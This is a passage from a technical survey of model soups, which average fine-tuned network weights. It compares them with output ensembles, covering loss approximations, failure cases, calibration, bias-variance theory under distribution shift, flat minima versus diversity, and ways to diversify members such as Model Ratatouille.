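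The argument gives no threshold for how close the members must be, because the size of the remaining term depends on how sharply the network's output curves between them. In practice, Ramé and colleagues relax the condition and require only that the members be linearly connected. They tested this on Office-Home by averaging two to nine networks fine-tuned with moderate settings. The soups were slightly but consistently more accurate than the ensembles.

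Two theoretical results from 2026 also rely on closeness. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the difference between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. If the models were exactly linear in their weights, their soup and their ensemble would be identical. The bound applies to fine-tuning that penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Song and Zheng give a bound for the average of two models, and it tightens as the models get closer. Both results help explain why nearby models can be averaged, but neither gives the distance at which averaging starts to fail.

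### Which has the lower loss, the soup or the ensemble?

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues approximated the difference in loss between a soup and an ensemble of two models. They reasoned that ensembles usually beat their members, so a soup that performs about as well as the ensemble should beat them too. A convex loss between the two models' weights would not be enough by itself, since its lowest point could be at one of the ends.

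Let θ_α = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ be the soup, and let the ensemble average the members' raw class scores in the same proportions. The approximation is

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ [α(1 − α)/2] · { −d²L_soup/dα² + β² · E_x Var_Y[Δf_Y(x)] }

A positive result means the ensemble has the lower loss. The factor α(1 − α)/2 is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/8. It is zero at either end, where the soup and the ensemble are the same single network.

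The first term in the braces is the curvature of the loss along the line between the members. If the loss is bowl-shaped, this curvature is positive, and the minus sign makes the term favour the soup.

The second term measures disagreement between the two members. Δf_Y(x) is the difference between their scores for class Y on input x. The variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, E_x averages it over inputs, and β is a factor that adjusts the confidence of the predictions. A variance cannot be negative, so this term never counts in the soup's favour. It is small when the members agree or when the soup is confident.

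The same disagreement between members adds much less to the soup's loss when the soup is nearly certain. Suppose there are two classes, β is 1, and the members' scores differ by 2 for one class and by 0 for the other. If the soup gives each class a probability of 50 percent, the variance is 1, and at the midpoint the term adds 0.125 to the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. If the soup gives one class 99 percent, the variance is about 0.04 and the term adds only 0.005.

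The two terms overlap. Loss can curve along the line because it is a curved function of the class scores, and also because the class scores may be a curved function of the weights. The disagreement term approximates the first effect, so adding it to the negative curvature leaves only the second. In a network that is linear in its weights, the two terms cancel and the formula gives zero, as it should. A bowl-shaped loss therefore favours the soup only if it curves more than the disagreement alone explains.

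The derivation assumes that the class scores are close to linear along the line. Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP networks, with 11 values of α for each, on ImageNet and its five variants. When they excluded networks trained with a high learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and generally had the right sign for the loss. The formula is thus most reliable where soups already work and less useful for predicting when they will fail. Its predictions were also far worse when β was fixed at 1 instead of fitted to the soup.

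### When averaging breaks

Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error on the plane through the pretrained CLIP network and two networks fine-tuned from it. When one network used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the other used the same rate or one ten times lower, the error formed a single basin with its lowest point between the two. When the second rate was ten times higher, the error rose along the path between them. Ensembles beat soups for pairs that included a network trained at a high rate, but both methods were less accurate than with moderate rates. Avoiding very high rates therefore makes soups work without giving up accuracy.

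Networks fine-tuned with different settings can still be averaged successfully. In another test, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the two networks at the ends of a range of learning rates, image distortions or optimisers. For most ranges, the average beat every single network in the range, including those in the middle. The main exceptions were learning-rate ranges that started at 10⁻⁴. Compatibility can also depend on less obvious details. In the search with the large ViT-G network, some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The greedy soup included runs that synchronised one step of this method across processors but left out those that did not, because adding them caused a large drop in accuracy.

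A pretrained network usually lacks a final layer for the new task's classes, so the practitioner has to add one. If each run starts with its own random final layer, the models no longer share all their starting weights. Ramé and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with 20 networks on the hidden "Art" domain of Office-Home.

| Starting final layer | Range of training settings | Soup accuracy (%) | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
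|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Moderate | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Moderate | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Giving each member a different final layer raised the ensemble's score by 1.4 points because it added diversity, but lowered the soup's by 2.3 because the weights no longer averaged well. Extreme settings lowered both scores, partly because some of the networks were themselves bad, but the soup lost 10.7 points and the ensemble only 1.8. That drop put the soup below the 62.9 percent that one ordinary network reached on this domain.

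To give every run the same starting final layer, the practitioner can draw one at random or first train the layer alone with the rest of the network frozen. With CLIP, the practitioner can also build the layer from the captions for the classes.

**Separate solutions in text classification.** Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are not always connected. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data fell into clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between clusters.

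Models in different clusters solved the task in different ways. One group relied on words that the two sentences shared, and would tend to conclude that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The other group was more sensitive to sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in paraphrase detection and in judging whether sentences are grammatical. With longer training, models near the centre of a cluster moved deeper into it, so the groups did not come together.

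The seed in these experiments set both the data order and the starting final layer, so the results do not show which of the two separated the models. The failed BERT soups of Wortsman and colleagues do not show this either. Those models had no new final layer, but their sweep included very high learning rates, which could also explain the failure. Juneja and colleagues add that a group of models may average poorly even if every pair in it averages well, because the loss can rise in the middle of the region between them, so a soup of many models needs to be tested as a whole.

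Averaging can fail for image models too. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging networks that differed in one setting. Varying only the random seed was most promising, but did not always work.

**Weak or narrow pretraining.** The ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k gained less from a soup than the CLIP version did. When Wortsman and colleagues varied only the seed, it also gained less from an output ensemble. An ensemble does not require connected weights, so loss barriers may have had little to do with the smaller gain from the soup.

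Studies of language models give more direct evidence that better pretraining makes weights easier to combine. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random changes to the weights and found a region where benchmark scores stayed almost constant. The region was wider in larger models, and pretraining could enlarge it further. This does not guarantee that two fine-tuned models can be averaged, because fine-tuning does not move weights in random directions. *Will it Merge?* (2026) studies merging itself and finds that fine-tuned knowledge survived merging better on examples and tasks that the base model already handled well.

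No single measurement reliably predicts whether averaging will work. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, compared many properties of pairs of models fine-tuned on separate tasks, using five merging methods. The best predictors depended on the method and the type of network, and on average only 64 percent of the top five were the same. The most consistent predictor was the alignment of the models' gradients. These are correlations from merging across tasks, which is harder than making an ordinary soup. *Self-Soupervision* notes that few cases of linear connectivity are known, and adds the case of networks that went through different kinds of self-supervised training before fine-tuning. For now, the practical check is to test the average on validation data, as a greedy soup does at every step.

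### What a soup does not inherit from an ensemble

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes as the discrepancy between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. To compute it, one groups the predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps.

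Wortsman and colleagues compared soups and ensembles of up to 20 CLIP networks that differed only in their seed. Both methods improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration. This is likely because neural networks are often overconfident, and averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence when those predictions differ. A soup averages the weights into a single network, so it has no separate predictions to average.

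Ensembles do not always have this advantage. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studied ensembles that predict El Niño, a recurring change in Pacific Ocean temperatures, and found them less well calibrated than their members. Averaging made the predictions more accurate but also less confident, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident.

Temperature scaling can often reduce poor calibration in a soup with little computation. It divides all the class scores by one number, chosen on validation data, and leaves the predicted class unchanged. One can apply it to the finished soup as to any other network. However, a number chosen on ImageNet may not suit sketches or paintings, so the method is a weaker remedy under distribution shift.

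Failed averaging can also harm a model's predicted probabilities more than its accuracy. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) averaged the weights of ensemble members that lay in different regions of weight space. The averaged models were less accurate than a single network, and they did even worse on a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A user who relies on the predicted probabilities may therefore underestimate the harm by checking only accuracy.

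Disagreement among an ensemble's members may warn the user about an unusual input. An ensemble can also combine networks with different architectures, whose weights cannot be averaged directly.

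## Why should differences between members help under distribution shift?

When members' weights lie close together, their soup gives nearly the same predictions as their output ensemble. In 2022, Ramé and colleagues used this similarity to extend an older theory of ensembles to soups. The theory divides expected error into parts, including bias and variance. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged but reduces the variance, especially when the members make different mistakes.

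### The parts of a soup's error

Two fine-tuning runs rarely produce the same network, because the data order, settings and sample of training images can vary. The prediction f(x) for an input x therefore varies too. Let y be the correct output, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all runs the training procedure could produce, including runs on other samples of training data.

- **Bias** is y − f̄(x), the error of the average prediction.
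- **Variance** is E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²], the spread of single runs around that average.
- **Covariance** is E[(f(x) − f̄(x)) · (f′(x) − f̄(x))], where f and f′ are two members of the same soup. It is high when both deviate from f̄ in the same direction on the same inputs. Members usually share their pretrained weights and training data, so some covariance is normal.

The theory measures error as a squared difference. For a single network,

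E[(y − f)²] = (y − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²] = bias² + variance

The cross term disappears because f − f̄ averages to zero.

An output ensemble of M members has the same average prediction f̄, so its bias is the same. Its variance is the expected square of [(f₁ − f̄) + … + (f_M − f̄)]/M. Multiplying out the square gives M terms in which a member meets itself, each equal to the variance, and M(M − 1) terms in which two different members meet, each equal to the covariance. Dividing by M² leaves variance/M + [(M − 1)/M] · covariance. For a soup, one must add the gap between soup and ensemble:

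expected error = bias² + variance/M + [(M − 1)/M] · covariance + O(Δ̄²)

Each part is an average over the test inputs. In the last part, the locality term, Δ̄² is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the member furthest from them.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores the locality term. The squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.08. The covariance is 0.06 for similar members and 0.03 for diverse ones.

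| Model | Bias² | Variance/M | Covariance part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.10 | 0.08 | none | 0.18 |
| 20 similar members | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| 20 diverse members | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0285 | 0.1325 |
| 5 diverse members | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.14 |

Five diverse members beat any number of similar ones, because adding similar members can never bring the error below 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

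If we again ignore the locality term, the soup's expected error is lower than a single network's by [(M − 1)/M] · (variance − covariance). This gain is never negative, because covariance cannot exceed variance. However, it is the gain over a typical member, and a practitioner with a finished sweep would otherwise use the best one.

The locality term limits how much diversity a soup can use, since members that predict differently tend to have weights further apart. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which soups of separately pretrained language models scored close to random on benchmarks. In the same paper, soups made in continued pretraining slightly outperformed output ensembles.

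### Diversity shift and variance

Training constrains a network's predictions more on inputs like the training data than on other inputs, so runs that agree on photographs may disagree on sketches. This is consistent with the two CLIP learning rates that gave nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet but very different accuracy on its variants.

To derive the effect, Ramé and colleagues assume a very wide network that behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions depend on a similarity K between inputs. They also assume that every training input x_S has the same similarity to itself, K(x_S, x_S) = λ, and almost none to the other training inputs. The variance at a test input x is then approximately

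variance(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ) · Σ K(x, x_S)²

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Each training example that resembles x lowers the variance. Suppose K(x, x) and λ are both 1 and only one training image resembles x at all. If its similarity to x is 0.8, the variance is 0.36, and if its similarity is 0.1, the variance is 0.99. Averaged over a whole test set, the variance grows with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two samples of inputs.

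The derivation rests on strong assumptions, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In practice, training images of the same class resemble each other, and networks have limited width. The Gaussian-process formula also normally describes networks with different random starting weights, but Ramé and colleagues apply it to runs that start from the same weights.

### Correlation shift and bias

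For the bias, Ramé and colleagues assume that labels contain no noise and that the average prediction f̄ is nearly correct on every input that can occur in training. This is plausible for a large network trained long enough on representative data. Let f_S(x) be the correct label in the training domain and f_T(x) the correct label in the test domain. The squared bias on test data is then approximately the sum of two parts:

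- the average of (f_T − f_S)² over test inputs that could also occur in training, counting the other inputs as zero. This is the correlation shift.
- the average of (f_T − f̄)² over test inputs that could not occur in training, again counting the others as zero. This is the support mismatch.

Under correlation shift, each member has learned f_S, and averaging only reproduces f_S more exactly. The members agree on the wrong answer.

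Support mismatch, where the test data contain kinds of input absent from training, complicates the pairing of bias with correlation shift and variance with diversity shift. Such inputs are a diversity shift, but they raise the bias if most runs make the same errors on them. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce this problem by giving different domains similar internal features. Even without new kinds of input, diversity shift can cause bias if the model is too simple. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) analyses linear regression, where the line that best fits the training inputs may not be the best fit for the test inputs, even though the relation between input and output stays the same.

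Colored MNIST directly tests correlation shift because the link between colour and label is reversed in one domain. The table gives accuracy on that domain for two ways of choosing models. IRM and Fishr are training methods designed to find cues that hold in every domain.

| Method | Chosen with training-domain images (%) | Chosen with test-domain images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10.3 | 21.5 |
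| Output ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Uniform soup of 20 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Greedy soup | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |

Poor weight averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensemble also failed, scoring 9.9 percent, and ensembling does not require the members' weights to be close together. The methods designed for such shifts did better only when they had labelled images from the test domain.

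Averaging may still help against misleading cues if the members rely on different ones. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) studied the average of the zero-shot CLIP model and a fine-tuned version, and counted images that the average classified correctly although both models were wrong. Suppose that the image shows a cow, and that the background misleads one model while the texture of the fur misleads the other. These probabilities are invented:

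| Model | Cow | Camel | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by background | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Misled by fur | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average still gives the correct class too little probability, but accuracy depends only on which class gets the most. With two classes, an output ensemble cannot make this kind of correction, because if every member gives the correct class less than half the probability, so does their average. Colored MNIST is an especially hard case for averaging because it has two classes and one dominant misleading cue.

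### The Office-Home experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested the role of diversity on Office-Home, where diversity shift dominates. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on clip art, product images and photographs, and tested it on the held-out "Art" domain. They then made soups of two to nine sets of weights, using either checkpoints saved every 50 batches from a single run or weights from separate runs with moderate settings and the same starting final layer.

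They measured prediction diversity for each pair of members as

diversity = (number of test images that only one of the two misclassifies) / (number that both misclassify)

For example, if both networks misclassify 300 images and exactly one network misclassifies each of another 150, the diversity is 150/300, or 0.5. A soup's diversity is the average over all pairs of its members.

A soup's gain over the mean accuracy of its members rose with diversity. For soups of nine, the fitted slope was 0.297 with accuracy expressed as a fraction, so 0.1 more diversity went with about three more percentage points of gain. The slope was steeper for larger soups, in line with the factor (M − 1)/M, which rises from 0.5 for two members to 0.89 for nine. Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern with a measure based on the networks' internal features, and again on the "Art" domain of PACS. These are correlations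 among soups drawn from the same collections of weights, so the results are not independent.

Members from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints of one run. To test whether this improved accuracy, Ramé and colleagues took 60 networks from 60 runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run. They ranked each group by validation accuracy, then started with the best network and added the next best to the average until all 60 were included. Both groups started at the same accuracy and improved as networks were added, but the average of separate runs gradually pulled ahead. The comparison matched the number of networks but not the training compute, since the first group took 60 runs and the second took one.

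As Ramé and colleagues added runs to a uniform soup, its accuracy rose and varied less. They judged ten runs to be enough on this domain.

### The case for flat minima

The main rival explanation is that averaging moves the weights towards the centre of a flat region of the loss, where distribution shift should raise the loss less. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. The loss on test data differs somewhat from the loss on training data, so its lowest point is at different weights. Suppose that near the minimum the training loss is 100w² for a sharp solution and w² for a flat one, where w is the distance from the lowest point. If the distribution shift moves both lowest points by 0.1, the loss rises to 1 at the sharp solution but only to 0.01 at the flat one. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region,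 and the average of several such points lies nearer the centre.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, developed this idea for distribution shift. SWAD is a method that averages weights from every step of part of a training run. They define the robust loss as the highest training loss within a distance γ of the current weights, and prove that, with high probability,

test loss < robust training loss + ½ · divergence + sampling term

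The divergence measures how much the training and test inputs differ, and the sampling term depends on the amount of training data. Flat solutions have a low robust loss, which lowers the upper bound on the test loss. The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same in every domain, so it does not cover correlation shift.

Their experiments on PACS fit the theory. They moved the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and measured the average rise in loss. SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ordinary training in every case. They also mapped the loss on the plane through three checkpoints of one run. The checkpoints lay near the edge of a flat region, with their average near its centre, for both the training loss and the loss on the hidden domain.

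Better accuracy on the training domains could not explain SWAD's gain on hidden domains. SWAD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the training domains and by 1.8 points on hidden domains. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from others, raised accuracy on the training domains by 1.0 point but lowered it on hidden domains by 1.5 points.

Flatness remains a popular explanation. Song and Zheng list the width and flatness of the low-loss region among the main conditions for successful merging. In October 2026, Buades and Lisani still described movement towards flatter regions as the common intuition. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) says researchers generally credit flat minima for the success of averaging weights from a single run, but calls the wider theory of merging fragmented.

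### Three objections to flatness

Ramé and colleagues argue that flatness cannot fully explain why averaging works under distribution shift.

The theorem treats flatness and shift separately, so flatness lowers the bound on the test loss by the same amount whether the shift is small or large. Flatness therefore gives no reason for averaging to help more under a large shift, whereas variance does, because it grows with diversity shift. The bound can also be uninformative. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as sets of images, so the divergence between them is close to its maximum of 2. The bound includes half of this divergence, which is close to 1, the highest loss possible in the proof. Flatness could still help in ways that the theorem does not capture. The analysis by Ramé and colleagues has a similar gap, because it does not bound the error from support mismatch.

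**A method that seeks flatness directly does worse than weight averaging.** Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes a small move in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. On the "Art" domain, SAM reached about the same flatness as a moving average of one run, but only 63.5 percent accuracy, against 65.0 for the moving average and 62.9 for ordinary training. This counts against flatness as the explanation for averaging's advantage, but how strongly depends on the measure of flatness. Ramé and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. Cha and colleagues used a different measure on PACS and found that SWAD, a weight-averaging method, reached flatter solutions than SAM, so flatness could still explain why averaging works better.

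**Adding SAM to averaging makes it worse.** Applying SAM in the training run gave flatter moving averages but no gain in accuracy on the "Art" domain. Soups lost accuracy when Ramé and colleagues trained their members with SAM:

| Model | Ordinary training (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Greedy soup, from 20 runs | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Uniform soup of 20 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Uniform soup of 60 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

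The differences are small but consistent. Cha and colleagues had found the same pattern on average over five datasets, where SAM improved single networks but made SWAD worse. If flatness were the whole explanation, SAM should have improved both. Ramé and colleagues found that two checkpoints from a SAM run shared more mistakes than two from an ordinary run. Cha and colleagues favour flatness as an explanation, but they also suspected that SAM had reduced the diversity of the weights.

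Later work on output ensembles supports this suspicion. According to *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024), SAM can make individual networks more accurate but also more alike, which reduces the benefit of combining them. The third objection is therefore the strongest of the three, because the diversity lost through extra flatness can outweigh the gain. It doesn't settle whether flatness would help if diversity stayed the same.

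### Separating the two explanations

Correlation shift cannot decide the matter. The diversity account predicts that averaging will fail, while the flatness theorem excludes the case by assumption.

Comparing a soup with an output ensemble of the same members can help show whether flatness or diversity explains the soup's gain. An output ensemble averages the members' predictions, not their weights, so it can't benefit from a flat loss around the averaged weights. The ensemble should therefore gain much less than the soup if flatness explains most of the soup's gain, and about the same if diversity does.

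In the original CLIP experiment, the output ensemble improved on the best single network by about 80 percent as much as the uniform soup did on the ImageNet variants. On the "Art" domain of Office-Home, the figure was about 70 percent. Most of the improvement therefore does not require averaging weights, which favours diversity as the explanation.

The soup's remaining advantage over the ensemble is harder to explain with the decomposition, which attributes any difference between the two to the locality term but doesn't determine which performs better. Curvature may be responsible. In Wortsman and colleagues' formula, which Ramé and colleagues cite as a first explanation, a loss that curves upwards between the members favours the soup.

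Some recent work supports a role for flatness. In *SAM-on-the-Curve*, Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) connected two independently trained networks by a curve through weight space, trained so that the loss was low both on the curve and near it. On severely blurred CIFAR-10 images, the network at the midpoint was up to 6.09 points more accurate than the midpoint of a curve trained only for low loss. Both curves joined the same kind of endpoints, so the result isolates flatness better than a comparison between averaging methods. But the midpoint of such a curve is itself trained, unlike a soup, which is a plain average that has not been optimised for flatness.

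*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR, three ways of distorting training images led to flatter minima than ordinary training. But Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, warns against treating flatness as a general sign of good performance on new data. In a synthetic task, tighter boundaries between classes made the minima sharper even when the models classified new data perfectly.

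In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of diversity. They trained several branches from one checkpoint of a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, changing the data order, learning rate or other settings. They compared averaging 12 checkpoints from one branch with averaging six from each of two branches, choosing from the same number of candidates in both cases. The two-branch average scored higher at every training length they compared, though the two branches together used twice as many training tokens.

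They also measured the angle between the main directions in which the two branches in each pair had moved. Pairs with more closely aligned directions gained less from averaging (correlation −0.80). Five branches give at most ten pairs, so this is limited evidence.

Their theory suggests that flatness and diversity need not be rivals. Near a minimum θ*, they approximate the loss by a bowl with curvature matrix H. For a model with randomly varying weights θ,

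expected excess loss = ½ · (E[θ] − θ*)ᵀ H (E[θ] − θ*) + ½ · tr(H · Cov(θ))

The left part is the loss from being off-centre on average, and the right part is the loss from random variation in the weights. Curvature multiplies the variation, so a soup can reduce the loss either by lying in a flatter region or by averaging out variation between its members. Averaging checkpoints of one branch reduces only the variation within that branch. Averaging N independent branches also divides the variation between branches by N, but errors common to them all remain.

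This variation is in the weights, whereas Ramé and colleagues measure the variance and covariance of predictions. Huang and colleagues also used ordinary language-model benchmarks, which do not isolate distribution shift, and did not compare the flatness of the averages. None of these studies varies flatness and diversity separately in soups tested on shifted data. Doing so would require comparing soups with equally accurate members and equal measured flatness but different prediction diversity, then changing flatness while holding diversity fixed. In 2025, Lee and Ngo still called it unclear why weight averaging works so well.

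## How are more diverse members produced, and what do they add?

A soup gains most when its members make errors on different inputs, because that lowers the covariance between their predictions. Besides varying the seed and settings, practitioners can change the data, the training objective, or the training that precedes the target task (the task the soup will be used for). The table lists the sources of diversity roughly in order of increasing compute.

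| Source of difference | What changes | What members share | Training beyond one run per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Order and random distortion of the images | Pretrained weights, starting final layer and settings | None |
| Training settings | Learning rate, weight decay, dropout | Pretrained weights, starting final layer and a moderate range of settings | None |
| Data split | Selection of training images | Pretrained weights, starting final layer and classes | None |
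| Training objective | Loss function | Pretrained weights, starting final layer and classes | Little or none |
| Auxiliary task | A round of training before the target task | Original pretrained weights and starting final layer | One run per auxiliary task |
| Starting checkpoint | The network from which fine-tuning starts | A common pretrained ancestor; without one, normally only an output ensemble works | From none, if the checkpoints exist, to one pretraining run per member |

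### Seeds, settings and data splits

Ramé and colleagues compared the diversity of pairs of networks on the "Art" domain of Office-Home. Two checkpoints from one run were less diverse than networks from two separate runs, even when that one run used extreme settings. Separate runs were more diverse when they also differed in settings, training images, objectives or the starting weights of the final layer. However, soups work poorly when the settings are extreme or the final layers start from different weights.

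The moderate range of training settings is narrow, with three learning rates (1, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁵), three levels of dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training), two levels of weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) and one batch size. The extreme range has learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes from 8 to 45.

On DomainBed's five real datasets, averaging the weights of all 20 networks from the usual sweep gave 67.6 percent accuracy with no additional training, compared with 65.6 percent for the network with the best validation score. Ensembling the outputs of the same 20 networks gave 67.2 percent.

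DomainBed also repeats every experiment with three random splits of the images into training and validation sets. Ramé and colleagues pooled the networks from all three splits and averaged 60, which raised accuracy to 68.0 percent. This took three times as many runs, and they attribute most of the improvement to averaging more networks. Pooling rules out a greedy soup because the networks have no common validation set.

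### Training objectives

Members can also minimise different losses. Ramé and colleagues combined members from ordinary training with members from two methods designed for data from several domains. Interdomain Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and CORAL penalises differences between domains in the statistics of the network's internal features. Runs with different objectives differed especially in their internal features. The table shows accuracy on the "Art" domain of Office-Home.

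| Objectives of the members | One network (%) | Soup of 20 (%) | Soup of 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Mixup | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 64.4 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary and Mixup | – | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary and CORAL | – | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| All three | – | 68.4 | 69.1 |

The soup with all three objectives was 1.1 points more accurate than the ordinary soup with 20 members and 1.4 points more accurate with 60. About half of that gain came from using a better objective, since Mixup alone gained 0.5 and 0.7 points. The remaining gain from mixing objectives is similar to the variation between data splits, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for the mixed soup of 20 and 0.6 for the Mixup soup. However, accuracy rose with every added objective at both sizes.

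Ramé and colleagues describe the two kinds of soup as having 20 and 60 members, which implies equal numbers of runs in each column. This matters because if the mixed soups in the middle column had pooled 20 runs per objective, the three-objective soup would contain 60 members, and its 68.4 percent would only equal the 60-member Mixup soup's score. The test also covers just one domain, and it requires knowing which domain each training image comes from.

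### Auxiliary tasks: Model Ratatouille

Public repositories contain many networks that different people have fine-tuned from the same pretrained model for different tasks. *Model Ratatouille* uses such networks as starting points for the members of a soup:

1. Take a pretrained network without its final layer.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on each auxiliary task, or download copies that others have already fine-tuned.
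3. Give every copy the same new final layer, trained for the target task on the original pretrained network while the rest of that network stays frozen.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
5. Average the resulting networks, either uniformly or by greedy selection.

Two older methods also use auxiliary tasks. Inter-training fine-tunes a network on one auxiliary task and then on the target task, so the user must find a suitable auxiliary task. Fusing averages the auxiliary networks first and fine-tunes from that average. Ratatouille averages only at the last step, so that each member can carry what it learned from its auxiliary task into the target task.

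The DomainBed experiment kept the usual 20 target runs. With Office-Home as the target, four runs started from the ImageNet-pretrained network. The other 16 started from copies of that network fine-tuned on one of the other four datasets, with four runs per dataset. The table shows results for three of the five datasets and the average over all five.

| Method | Target runs | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Average (%) |
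|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 20 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 65.6 |
| Best inter-trained network | 20 | 89.0 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 65.6 |
| Fusing | 20 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 65.8 |
| Greedy soup | 20 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 67.5 |
| Greedy Ratatouille | 20 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 67.9 |
| Uniform soup | 20 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Uniform Ratatouille | 20 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 68.1 |
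| Uniform soup | 60 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 68.0 |
| Uniform Ratatouille | 60 | 89.8 | 73.5 | 52.0 | 68.3 |

Ratatouille's best score, 68.3 percent, comes from 60 runs, so the fair comparison is with the 60-run soup's 68.0 percent, not the greedy soup's 67.5 percent, which comes from 20 runs. With equal numbers of target runs, auxiliary tasks added 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Nearly all of the gain came from PACS and Office-Home. Scores on VLCS and DomainNet changed by at most 0.3 points. On Terra Incognita, whose photographs of wild animals have little in common with the auxiliary datasets, inter-training and fusing both scored below ordinary fine-tuning, while uniform Ratatouille matched the uniform soup. Averaging models fine-tuned from many starting points therefore protects against a badly chosen auxiliary task. Greedy Ratatouille lost more than two points on this dataset because selecting members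 by in-distribution accuracy left only a few in the average.

These comparisons do not count the auxiliary training. If someone else has already shared the auxiliary networks, Ratatouille needs no more training than an ordinary sweep. Otherwise it needs at least one additional run per auxiliary dataset. Training the ordinary soup's members for longer on Office-Home, to test whether the extra training alone explained the gain, narrowed the gap but never closed it. With 20 members, Ratatouille scored 68.1 percent, about the same as an ordinary soup with 60.

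**Evidence that the members are more diverse.** *Model Ratatouille* measures the diversity of two networks with the Q-statistic. Let a be the number of test images that both classify correctly, d the number that both misclassify, and b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second classifies correctly:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), and diversity = 1 − Q

If a is 600, d is 200, and b and c are 100 each, then Q is about 0.85 and diversity about 0.15. If the two networks' errors were independent, ad would equal bc and diversity would be 1.

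On the "Art" domain, some networks were fine-tuned directly from ImageNet, while others were first trained on DomainNet. Pairs with one network of each kind were more diverse than pairs of the same kind, and the difference persisted throughout target training. Soups were most accurate when about half their members were of each kind. In soups of 20 members, accuracy also tended to rise as the number of auxiliary tasks grew from one to five.

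Diversity and the gains from averaging were both lower on in-distribution data. Someone who expects no distribution shift may only need to choose the single best starting point. Connectivity also failed on one VLCS domain and when neither the auxiliary task nor the target resembled the pretraining task.

### Self-supervised training without labels

Ratatouille needs labelled auxiliary datasets. *Self-Soupervision* avoids them by varying self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The main experiment used four self-supervised methods. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. MoCoV3 trains it to give similar features to altered versions of one image and different features to other images. MMCR and LeJEPA also train it to give similar features to altered versions of an image, but they keep features varied without explicitly pushing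 pairs of images apart.

The team started from one network pretrained with MAE on ImageNet and trained four copies of it for five more passes over the ImageNet training images, using a different method for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy on the labelled images for ten passes and averaged the four in 64 different proportions. On all eight test sets, the best result came from a mixture and the worst from a single copy.

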